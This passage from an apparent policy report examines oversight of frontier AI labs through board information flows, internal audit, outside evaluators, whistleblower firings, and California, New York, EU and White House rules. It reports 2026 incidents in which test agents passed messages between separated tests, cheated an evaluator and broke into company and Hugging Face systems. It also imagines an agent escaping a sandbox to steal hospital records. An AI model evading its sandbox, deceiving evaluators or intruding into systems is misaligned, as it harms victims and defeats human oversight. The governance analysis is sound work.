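Versions of the argument appear in the other frameworks. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it can confirm that another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. It must announce the change, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and stay more protective than that developer. Google can count a rival's weak protections as a reason to think its own release adds little danger. These provisions are sensible for a single company, but if every company used them, the least careful developer would set the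 standard and the rest could lower their protections to just above that level. That is close to the outcome Anthropic warned about, and it could happen without any developer pausing.

The argument against pausing is a good reason for one company to avoid a long halt when a rival is close behind, but a weak reason to reject a pause of a few weeks after a model has done something alarming. Anthropic's old promise covered both kinds of pause. The company could have dropped the indefinite halt and kept a duty to stop publicly for a fixed time after a serious incident. Judging by its own experience over the summer, this would have done the company little harm.

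A head who believes the argument should also want rules that stop everyone at once. Amodei signed the employees' letter, and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it within hours. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. The letter's supporters were asking the government for help, but in the week of OpenAI's second pause, President Trump told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", according to Condon.

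## How a board learns what is happening inside

Directors can stop a dangerous training run only if someone tells them about it, and at most laboratories that person is the chief executive or someone the chief executive chose. Helen Toner found out about ChatGPT from Twitter while on OpenAI's board. No published rule requires anyone to tell OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee when Sam Altman, the chief executive, has overruled his safety advisers. Delaware's duty of oversight requires directors to set up a way to hear about serious risks, but lets them decide how it works.

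A head may hide bad news from the board, but the incidents of 2026 suggest that the head may also not know about it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), relying on a brief by a UN scientific panel, reports that OpenAI's engineers noticed in May that agents in internal tests were making connections they weren't supposed to make, but didn't understand the wider significance until an audit in July. Over those months the agents passed messages between tests that should have been separate, cheated an evaluator, and got into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found three cases, later four, in which its models had entered real organisations' systems. Before OpenAI's audit and Anthropic's search, even a candid chief executive of either company could probably have told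 the directors very little of this.

### The three lines model

Many banks and airlines deal with the same problem by splitting the work on risk among three groups. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) proposes that AI companies do this too.

In the three lines model, the first line is the people who make and run the product and manage the risks it creates. The second line is specialists who help them, monitor them and challenge their choices. Both lines belong to management. The third line is internal audit, a separate team that checks whether everyone else is managing risk properly and reports directly to the board.

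Suppose a laboratory tests how well a new agent can hack. It runs the test in a sandbox, a part of its network meant to have no internet access. The logs then show that the agent fetched a page from an outside website.

The research lead who runs the test is in the first line. She built the sandbox, so it's her job to stop the test, close the gap and report it. She also has a release date to meet, and the gap looks like a typing mistake.

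The safety team, who wrote the rules for sandboxes, are the second line. They read her report and ask whether the agent went looking for the gap and whether other teams' sandboxes have the same one. They can tell her to leave the test switched off until they know, but they can only ask about incidents that somebody reports.

The internal auditor, in the third line, checks how alarms were handled and doesn't test the agent. Three months later he picks forty alarms at random from the logs and traces what happened to each. Nine never reached the safety team because researchers had marked them as minor. He reports this to the board's audit committee, which he can do without the chief executive's permission, and the directors learn that the safety team's reassuring reports covered only the incidents it had heard about.

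OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does roughly the job of the safety team in this example. Altman's power to choose its members is normal for a group inside management, but it is a good reason to have auditors as well. In 2022 Schuett found no public sign that laboratories such as OpenAI and DeepMind used the model. The big technology companies seemed to have internal audit teams, though none mentioned the model in its filings.

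In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) then made a fuller case for internal auditors alone. He thought they could spot safety practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture of the risk, and be a point of contact for whistleblowers. He also warned that audits slow people down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that auditors are of little use if they can't recognise a bad safety practice.

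There is little evidence that any of this works. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, three-quarters said their organisation followed the three lines model, but Schuett found no good study of whether it reduces risk. There is some evidence for internal audit by itself. In a survey of 37 audit chiefs at multinational companies in Germany, for example, managers of audited units perceived a bigger fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones, though the sample was small and the survey measured only perceptions. Critics of the model say that the specialists drift towards the views of the profit-seeking staff they work beside, and that layers of checking give everyone a false sense of security. Two scholars Schuett cites argue that putting several people in charge leaves no one really responsible.

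A laboratory doesn't need strong evidence to try employing auditors. A dozen would cost very little compared with a training run, and they look for warnings that staff have raised but that haven't reached the top of the company.

### What the auditors would examine

By late 2025, laboratories were paying outsiders to test particular models and certify the laboratories' computer security. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) saw little evidence that anyone was checking whether laboratories followed their own safety frameworks. Their paper, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, examines the practical choices a laboratory would face if it wanted auditors to check this.

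Auditors could examine the model, for instance by checking that its filters block questions about weapons. They could examine the systems around it, such as the logs that should show an agent leaving its sandbox. Or they could examine decisions, such as whether anyone had overridden the release rules. Audits of models give the most direct evidence, but they are expensive, delay releases, and go out of date as people find new ways around the safeguards. Audits of decisions are cheap and stay valid longest. An impatient board would probably choose those, and would then have missed the strange traffic of May 2026, which involved logs and sandboxes.

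Audits can also lag behind model releases. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so an auditor who visited once a year could find that the company had released three models since the last visit.

The hardest choice is how much the auditors may see. An auditor who can read code and logs will learn far more than one who sees only policies and organisation charts, but is also one more person who could leak sensitive material. A laboratory can reduce that risk by letting different auditors see different things, making them read sensitive material in a secure room, or ending their access after a fixed time. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed team, in which an employee runs the audits and brings in outside specialists. This seems sensible as long as the employee's pay doesn't depend on the share price, because an audit chief with a lot of stock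 would have a strong reason to overlook problems in the month before a public offering.

### Grades for the safety frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored each of the twelve safety frameworks that developers had published by 2025 from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria. The criteria were taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. The governance criteria cover who makes decisions, who advises on and challenges them, audit, board oversight, risk culture and openness.

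Overall scores ranged from 8% for the Canadian company Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. The table shows the companies that appear elsewhere in this report.

| Developer | Overall | Governance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 20% |
| Best existing practice on every item | 54% | 75% |

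The biggest gap in governance was the lack of an executive responsible for risk. Only Anthropic described such a post in any detail, and the median score on this item was zero. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit.

The bottom row of the table shows that a company copying the best rule any rival had already written for each item would score 75% on governance. Most companies could therefore improve a great deal by adopting rules that already exist. Appointing a risk officer, for example, is standard practice at banks, whereas nobody knows how to set a good threshold for a dangerous ability.

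Stelling and colleagues are open about the limits of their grades. They graded documents, so a company with good habits but a short framework does badly. Google DeepMind's 12% may be an example, since its framework doesn't mention Alphabet's internal audit team, though that team may not look at model safety. They graded Anthropic's policy as it stood before the company dropped its promise to pause. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

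Other graders, who assess more than the frameworks, rank the companies differently. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, also ranks Google DeepMind above Meta in its AI Safety Index, which uses 33 indicators across six areas.

### Outside evaluators, and who can send them home

An outside evaluator can tell a board things that employees may be afraid to say. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let two AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, into the company to investigate. According to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), they had six days, which critics said was too short. METR published a detailed report in late August.

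In September Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic on the same terms as employees. Altman called this "a great idea" on September 12, and at the end of the month OpenAI signed the White House accord, which includes a commitment to use an external auditor.

A laboratory can still end the evaluators' access. It invites them, usually decides what they see, and can decline to invite them again. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare Anthropic's plan with bank supervision, which Anthropic had cited as a model, and find that the plan lacks three features of that system. A bank has to pay its supervisor. The supervisor can move from a question to a warning to an order, and everyone knows the next step in advance. At the end of those steps the supervisor can take action, such as freezing a product, whereas an evaluator working inside a laboratory can only write a report.

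They want evaluators to have independent funding and the power to halt certain actions, such as letting agents operate outside a sandbox. But this power only helps if someone uses it. As they point out, the Swiss financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest powers over the bank, which collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

If the aim is only to inform the board, a smaller change would mostly be enough. The board could hire the evaluators, receive their reports first and be the only body that can end their access. American listed companies already treat their financial auditors this way, through the board's audit committee. A chief executive could still be unhelpful to the evaluators but couldn't remove them.

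### OpenAI's exit terms in 2024

Employees are the other source of information that doesn't pass through the organisation's head. Former employees should be the frankest, but until May 2024 OpenAI asked people who left to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, which for some was worth millions of dollars.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned that spring, spoke publicly about his concerns anyway. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI, credits him with helping to prompt the "Right to Warn" letter of June 2024, in which current and former employees of AI companies asked for the freedom to raise concerns. By then the press had exposed the exit terms. Altman said he hadn't known about the threat to people's equity, and OpenAI withdrew it. If he was telling the truth, he is another head who didn't know what his own company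 was doing.

Another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, had written a memo criticising OpenAI's security and shared it with members of the board. By his account, OpenAI later told him that the memo was why it was firing him rather than just warning him. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #8*, concluded that if this was true, OpenAI was hiding critical information from its own directors. The allegation rests on one man's memory of a conversation, but it is serious because employees who can be fired for writing to the board are unlikely to do so.

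### The dismissals of October 2026

Around October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, were researchers who had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also METR's technical contact at OpenAI. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

OpenAI first said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On October 9 it added that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations. OpenAI did not describe the violations,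 name the outside group that had allegedly received the information, or link the firings to METR. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

The three gave reasons that differed from the company's and from one another's. Korbak said OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. A security guard took his badge and walked him out.

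Balesni had been working on an agreement between companies to keep AI models' reasoning readable so that people can monitor it. He said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". The three wrote in their joint letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from the material he shared.

Wang's case was about an executive's email account. She said OpenAI had given her access to it for recruiting, and that the IT staff never removed her access, though she asked them to when she no longer needed it. According to Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, she then opened one of the executive's messages by accident and reported it within minutes.

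In the four-page letter, dated October 8, the three also denied leaking worries about the monitoring of the Astra model to the news site The Information. They feared that OpenAI would use the firings to justify ending its work with METR or sharply reducing auditors' access. They also thought that talk about their dismissal had made former colleagues "afraid to speak".

Koch wrote his article with two others, including Alex Turner, the researcher who had resigned from DeepMind over military work. They accuse OpenAI of promising to share information with evaluators and then firing people for sharing it. They campaign for whistleblowers, so their view is unsurprising, but the timing does look bad because OpenAI had signed the White House accord two days earlier.

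OpenAI's position deserves more credit than it got online. A company that holds some of the most valuable and dangerous software can't let each employee decide what to tell outsiders. Details of its infrastructure would be very useful to a thief, even if the employee meant them only for a friendly nonprofit. Employers also often have legal reasons to say little about people they have dismissed.

The two accounts may both be true. OpenAI's managers could have thought that Korbak and Balesni told outsiders more than the rules allowed, while the two men thought that telling them was the assignment. In that case the real fault was that nobody had written down what METR was entitled to hear. An access agreement with a clear list would have protected the company's secrets and the researchers' jobs. But OpenAI gave neither its staff nor the public enough detail to check this reading, so engineers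 now have good reason to say no when an evaluator asks whether there is anything else to look at.

The three fired researchers addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee, among other bodies, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). That was sensible, because the committee could demand the investigators' file and judge whether the firings were about secrecy or about METR. If it relied on a summary from the executives who fired them, it would be as dependent on management's account as Toner was in 2022.

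### What the law protected

The law probably did little to help the three. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI as saying that California protects employees who take their concerns to the government, law enforcement or people inside the company. Bullock knew of no law protecting those who tell a private outside group.

Whether the law protects a warning depends on its subject as well as its recipient. California's general whistleblower statute covers reports that a company is breaking the law, but not reports of serious dangers that break no law, as LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains. The state's frontier AI law, SB 53, partly fills this gap by protecting reports of catastrophic risk, which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. But this protection covers only a vaguely defined group of employees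 responsible for critical safety incidents, according to Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*. Korbak and Balesni, who investigated such an incident, might well belong to this group, though Wang might not.

An employee has some protection when reporting a catastrophic risk to a state official, but none when reporting it to an evaluator the employer invited in. Bullock thought the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to outside safety groups. He has a point if the law would cover any group an employee chooses. A narrower rule, covering only evaluators with a formal contract and secure ways of receiving information, would avoid most of the danger.

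The three might have a better case if they could show that OpenAI dismissed them for raising concerns inside the company. Balesni had worked with its board and senior executives, so he could presumably cite internal conversations. But it is hard to prove why a company fired someone, and OpenAI has given a different reason.

Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that on October 31 twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep OpenAI's pause in place until independent oversight existed.

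### A governance map and a register of decisions

The same month, Rosenbacke and colleagues proposed that a laboratory publish a governance map showing who can start a large training run, release a model or let agents out of a sandbox, who can override each of these people, and who must be told about the override. The laboratory would also keep a register of important decisions. It could do both by itself, without slowing down or revealing how its models work.

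Each entry in the register would record who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who made the decision, whether it could still be reversed, and what happened afterwards. Staff would write everything except the outcome before acting, so that nobody could add an objection later to look good. A public summary would name the person who decided, but the objectors' names would stay confidential so that a junior researcher could object without being punished for it.

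The proposal requires a laboratory to give specific answers: a name, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and an example of a stop it has used or tested. Rosenbacke and colleagues would rather a laboratory plainly admit that it has never stopped anything than describe its procedures.

The map is plainly a good idea. It would take very little to produce and would give outsiders information they now have to guess at. Google would have to identify "the appropriate governance function" that accepts its safety cases. Anthropic would have to explain whether its board votes on releases. OpenAI would have to write down who tells the Safety and Security Committee when Altman has overruled his advisers. If nobody does, the directors and the public would learn that at the same time.

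Companies are less likely to accept the register. In the MPower case, the shareholders complained that there was no record of the directors balancing anything, and they lost. A register would give the next shareholders who sue the record they need, with names on it. Company lawyers know this and would push for entries so vague that no court could use them. The proposal's answer is that a written record also helps defend a reasonable decision that turned out badly. That's true, but it will reassure careful executives more than careless ones.

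Somebody also has to choose which decisions go in the register. Rosenbacke and colleagues want it to include early, routine choices, such as which incidents staff classed as minor. They are right, because a disaster may start there. But a large laboratory makes such choices constantly, and directors who meet a few times a year can't read thousands of entries. They would need an internal auditor to take a sample, follow each case to its end and report the ones that went wrong.

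## What laws and the White House accord ask of leaders

Since January 2026, California has required the biggest developers to publish their safety frameworks and follow them. The European Union has comparable rules with much larger fines, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027. No law yet requires a laboratory to publish a governance map or keep a register of its decisions. In September 2026, the White House also got six companies to promise to hire auditors and have a board committee read the results, but it set no penalty for breaking that promise.

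The laws and the White House accord all bind companies, and only a few of their provisions cover what the head of a laboratory has to do.

### California's SB 53

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 1, 2026. It covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, which also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The leading companies exceed both thresholds, while the Alan Turing Institute is far below both.

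A large developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased models from theft. It must also cover models that the company uses only internally, and the "internal governance practices" that make sure staff follow the rules. The law doesn't dictate what the company decides on these points, so it may publish a framework in which the chief executive makes all the final decisions, as OpenAI's did in 2025.

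With each new model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments and explain how far outsiders took part in them. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, the company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models internally. The public can't request copies of the summaries sent to the office.

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. Theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and loss of control of a model count only if someone is killed or hurt. Harm from an actual catastrophe also counts. The only other case is a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke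 it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents may therefore not have been reportable. Nobody is known to have been hurt, so the attack would count only if the agents' cheating met the test for deception. The reporting deadline also starts only when the company discovers the incident, and OpenAI took about two months to understand what its agents were doing. A company that monitors its models badly will discover fewer incidents to report.

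SB 53 also forbids any "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risk from a developer's models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. This is the rule a chief executive is most likely to break personally, because they give the interviews, but the company would pay the fine.

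The whistleblower provisions give leaders their clearest task. Besides banning retaliation against certain employees, the law requires a large developer to run an anonymous channel for their warnings. The developer must share those warnings, and what it did about them, with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, but it may leave out any officer or director whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing. The chief executive therefore can't lawfully keep these warnings from the board, though this covers only problems that an employee has noticed and is willing to report.

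Only California's attorney general can sue for a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in $1 million roughly every twelve minutes in the first nine months of 2026. A single fine is too small to deter a company, but several violations would add up, and a public lawsuit would be embarrassing, especially for a listed company.

SB 53 may matter more through shareholder lawsuits in Delaware than through enforcement in California. Shareholders who accuse directors of failed oversight usually need to point to a breach of law, and until 2026 few laws covered frontier safety. Now a board that knowingly lets its company ignore its own safety framework is letting it break a statute, so a violation that brings a million-dollar fine could also lead to a much more expensive lawsuit.

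People injured by a model can't sue under SB 53, but they can under other laws. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a class action over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that OpenAI violated California's computer-fraud law. The plaintiffs argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence.

Much of the statute's effect depends on how officials apply it, for instance how they interpret the definition of an incident. In *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi (2026) argues that California's choices here will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. New York has already copied much of the law.

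### New York's RAISE Act

The New York legislature passed a much tougher bill in June 2025. It would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, that December, on condition that the legislature rewrite it to resemble California's law. The rewrite dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

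The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Like SB 53, it applies its main duties to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million and requires them to publish a safety framework and report incidents. Unlike SB 53, it sets a 72-hour deadline for those reports and creates an office to oversee developers inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. The attorney general brings lawsuits under the law. It has no equivalent of California's whistleblower rules, so it doesn't give directors the quarterly reports those rules require.

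The ban that New York dropped would have affected the head of a laboratory far more than any provision it kept. A chief executive would have had to decide whether a release was lawful, and a judge could later have disagreed. Under the final versions of both states' laws, a company can probably release a model it knows to be dangerous, as long as it describes the danger accurately and follows its own framework.

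### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose AI model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Its duties for these models began in August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine companies for breaking them since August 2, 2026. For models already on the market when the duties began, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

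Under Article 53, every provider must keep technical documents about its model, give information to businesses that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office and protect the models against theft and attack.

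The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a provider to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Alphabet's revenue was $350 billion in 2024, so its maximum fine would be about $10.5 billion if the Commission counted all of that revenue.

The Act itself doesn't assign any of these duties to a chief executive or a board, but the accompanying code of practice does.

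### Commitment 8 of the code of practice

The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act. Its safety chapter contains ten commitments for companies whose models carry systemic risk. In Commitment 8, a company promises to define who is responsible for those risks at every level of the company, to give those people enough resources, and to promote a healthy risk culture.

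The code divides the responsibility into four jobs and describes an arrangement that the Commission will presume to be good enough:

- A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body, oversees how the company manages risk.
- The executives who run the risky activities, such as the head of research, own the risks and deal with serious incidents.
- At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them. This person can't also run research or product development.
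- An internal auditor or someone similar, with outside help where appropriate, assures the board that the system works.

This is close to the three lines model that Schuett recommended to AI companies in 2022. The rule about the monitoring executive is the most demanding part, since hardly any laboratory's safety framework described such a post in 2025. Sam Altman couldn't fill the post at OpenAI because he oversees both research and products.

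A company may choose a different arrangement if it can justify it, and the phrase "another suitable independent body" could cover many kinds of body. Companies send the details to the AI Office, and the public may see only a summary. Still, an official in Brussels can now ask a laboratory who is responsible for a given risk, which gives laboratories a reason to assign someone.

The resources have to include staff, money, information and computing power. A healthy risk culture is harder to check, but the code lists some signs of it, such as leaders who set the right tone and staff who say in anonymous surveys that they feel able to raise concerns. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 probably made its staff less likely to say this. The company should also remind staff every year of its whistleblower policy.

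The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, France's Mistral, Germany's Aleph Alpha, Canada's Cohere and the software company ServiceNow, along with more than a dozen smaller firms. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains Commitment 8. Meta refused to sign. It must still obey the Act and show by other means that it does, but it is not bound by Commitment 8.

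The code has no fines of its own, but the Commission takes a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine under the Act.

### A break-in in March 2027

Suppose that in March 2027 a laboratory is testing a new version of a model it already sells in Europe. An agent built on it escapes its sandbox and copies patient records from a hospital in Ohio. Nobody is hurt, and the engineers shut the agent down within an hour.

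The laboratory has signed the EU code, which requires it to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model to the AI Office within five days. Its lawyers might argue that this duty doesn't apply because the new version isn't on the European market yet. If that argument fails, the laboratory must report the hospital incident by that deadline.

The company may not have to report the incident to California. There was no death, injury or billion-dollar loss, so it must report only if the agent deceived its developer in a way that showed an increased risk of catastrophe. New York borrowed most of its definitions from California, so its 72-hour deadline may never start either. The hospital will presumably complain, and laws on computer crime and medical privacy would apply, but the two American statutes written for frontier AI might both be irrelevant, even though the laboratory and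 the hospital are American.

An engineer who thinks the company is downplaying the incident can use the anonymous channel. If the channel works, the directors see the warning by the end of the quarter. They should hear much sooner if the company is keeping the promises it made at the White House.

### The White House accord

Before September 2026, the Trump administration had asked companies for access to their models rather than for changes to how they ran themselves. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) describes a June 2 executive order that asked companies to voluntarily give the government early access to their models. The final order cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30.

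The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, covers how the companies that signed it organise themselves. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. The document, also called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", has two pages, one of them for signatures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists those who signed with Trump as Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia and, for OpenAI, its president Greg Brockman. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

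It sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training as well as after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should keep models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
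3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this, receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that problems get fixed.

On paper this goes further than SB 53, which doesn't require a company to have an outside auditor or a board committee. The fourth layer is particularly useful because it gives the auditors a way to reach the directors. If a company kept this promise, its chief executive would find it much harder to be the board's only source of information.

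The committee would affect each company differently. Anthropic already has a board committee on safety and risk. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board, so OpenAI would have to either count that committee or create another at the company. At SpaceX, any committee would have to oversee Musk, who can replace most of the board.

The accord has no enforcement mechanism. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to Duball. But the laboratories were already morally bound by their promises to benefit humanity, and the question is still what happens when they break one. Trump also told reporters that it was "very hard" for outsiders to get into these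 models, although the accord signed that day promises to let them in.

### The deadlines

The accord had no dates. In October Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The task force met the six companies in early December, and the White House then published a timetable (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

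By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It should also "aim to hold" a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

Outsiders will be able to check very little of this. The roadmap is the only item a company has to announce. A company could hire its auditor on December 31 and get the first report in 2028 because, as Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline. A promise to aim to hold a meeting also seems hard to break.

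The accord still has some advantages. Its first deadline came about three months after the signing, which is very fast for government. It also includes Meta, which wouldn't sign the EU code. Zuckerberg told reporters that "this is a start", and the text raises the possibility of making the measures law later. If the auditors turn out to be good, Congress would have a working system to copy.

Critics wanted much more. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that the "only way" to reduce the risks is legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies. His claim is probably too strong, since OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in 2026 without a law requiring it, although they decided for themselves when to stop and when to start again.

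The promises may also be slightly more enforceable than the White House intended. A company that falsely announced that an independent auditor was checking its controls could be violating SB 53, which forbids misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. Federal law also bans deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces that ban, and Duball noticed that Trump left the FTC out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. It would be much harder to sue a company for quietly missing a deadline than for lying about meeting it.

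The table compares the five instruments as they stood in early December 2026.

| Instrument | Who is covered | Task for leaders | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force | Frontier developers; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Officers and directors receive staff warnings every quarter | California's attorney general; the Office of Emergency Services receives reports | $1 million per violation |
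| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same companies | No equivalent to the quarterly warnings | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services; the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act, in force | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU; more duties above 10²⁵ operations | None assigned by title | The Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
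| EU code of practice | Companies that signed it | A board-level body oversees risk; named executives own and monitor it | The AI Office | None of its own |
| White House accord | Six signatories | An independent board committee receives the auditors' reports | An auditor that the company hires | None |

### The bills in Congress

By December 4, 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI. Transformer compared them that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*. None is law. All three would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

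Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the mildest for the head of a laboratory, since the revised version sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model, so Altman or Pichai could no longer approve a release alone, though either could still withhold a model.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Chief executives could not turn them away, as they can METR. Developers would also be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, so a hospital harmed by a model could claim its losses from the developer. The government could require limits on how fast a model's abilities grow. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, a long time in a field where major models come out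 every few months.

The bills are unlikely to pass for now. Duball reported at the end of September that Trump still opposed federal legislation and that Congress was at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the legislative ideas in an earlier report by a House AI task force.

### Hassabis's standards body

In July 2026, a month before he stopped running Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis proposed a standards body for frontier AI as a middle way. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private nonprofit that regulates American stockbrokers.

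FINRA writes rules for brokerage firms and inspects the firms. It can fine or expel a firm that breaks the rules, and can bar individuals from the industry. Its members fund it, so it can hire people who understand the business. This is attractive for AI because governments struggle to match the laboratories' salaries and legislators can't keep up with the technology. A body with its own engineers could update a test for dangerous hacking in weeks.

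But FINRA works because it has legal backing. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its decisions. A company could leave an AI body with voluntary membership if it disliked a ruling. Such a body would be much like the accord, whose signatories have already agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

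Self-regulators can also trust important members too much. FINRA oversaw Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm without discovering that he was running one of the largest frauds in history. Frontier AI has only a handful of leading companies, so an AI self-regulator would depend on each of them for a large share of its budget. Hassabis's idea would therefore need a statute to work, though it could be shorter than any of the three bills. Congress would have to make membership compulsory and give a public agency final authority, but could leave the technical rules to the new body.

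### How legal demands meet a mission

SB 53 can make a company's own promise legally enforceable, because it penalises a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". Previously, only OpenAI could enforce its rule that it must halt development of a model at the Critical level. If that rule counts as part of its framework under SB 53, California's attorney general could now ask a judge whether OpenAI's partial pause in August 2026 was enough of a halt. OpenAI might answer that the rule is in a separate document from the framework it published to comply with the law.

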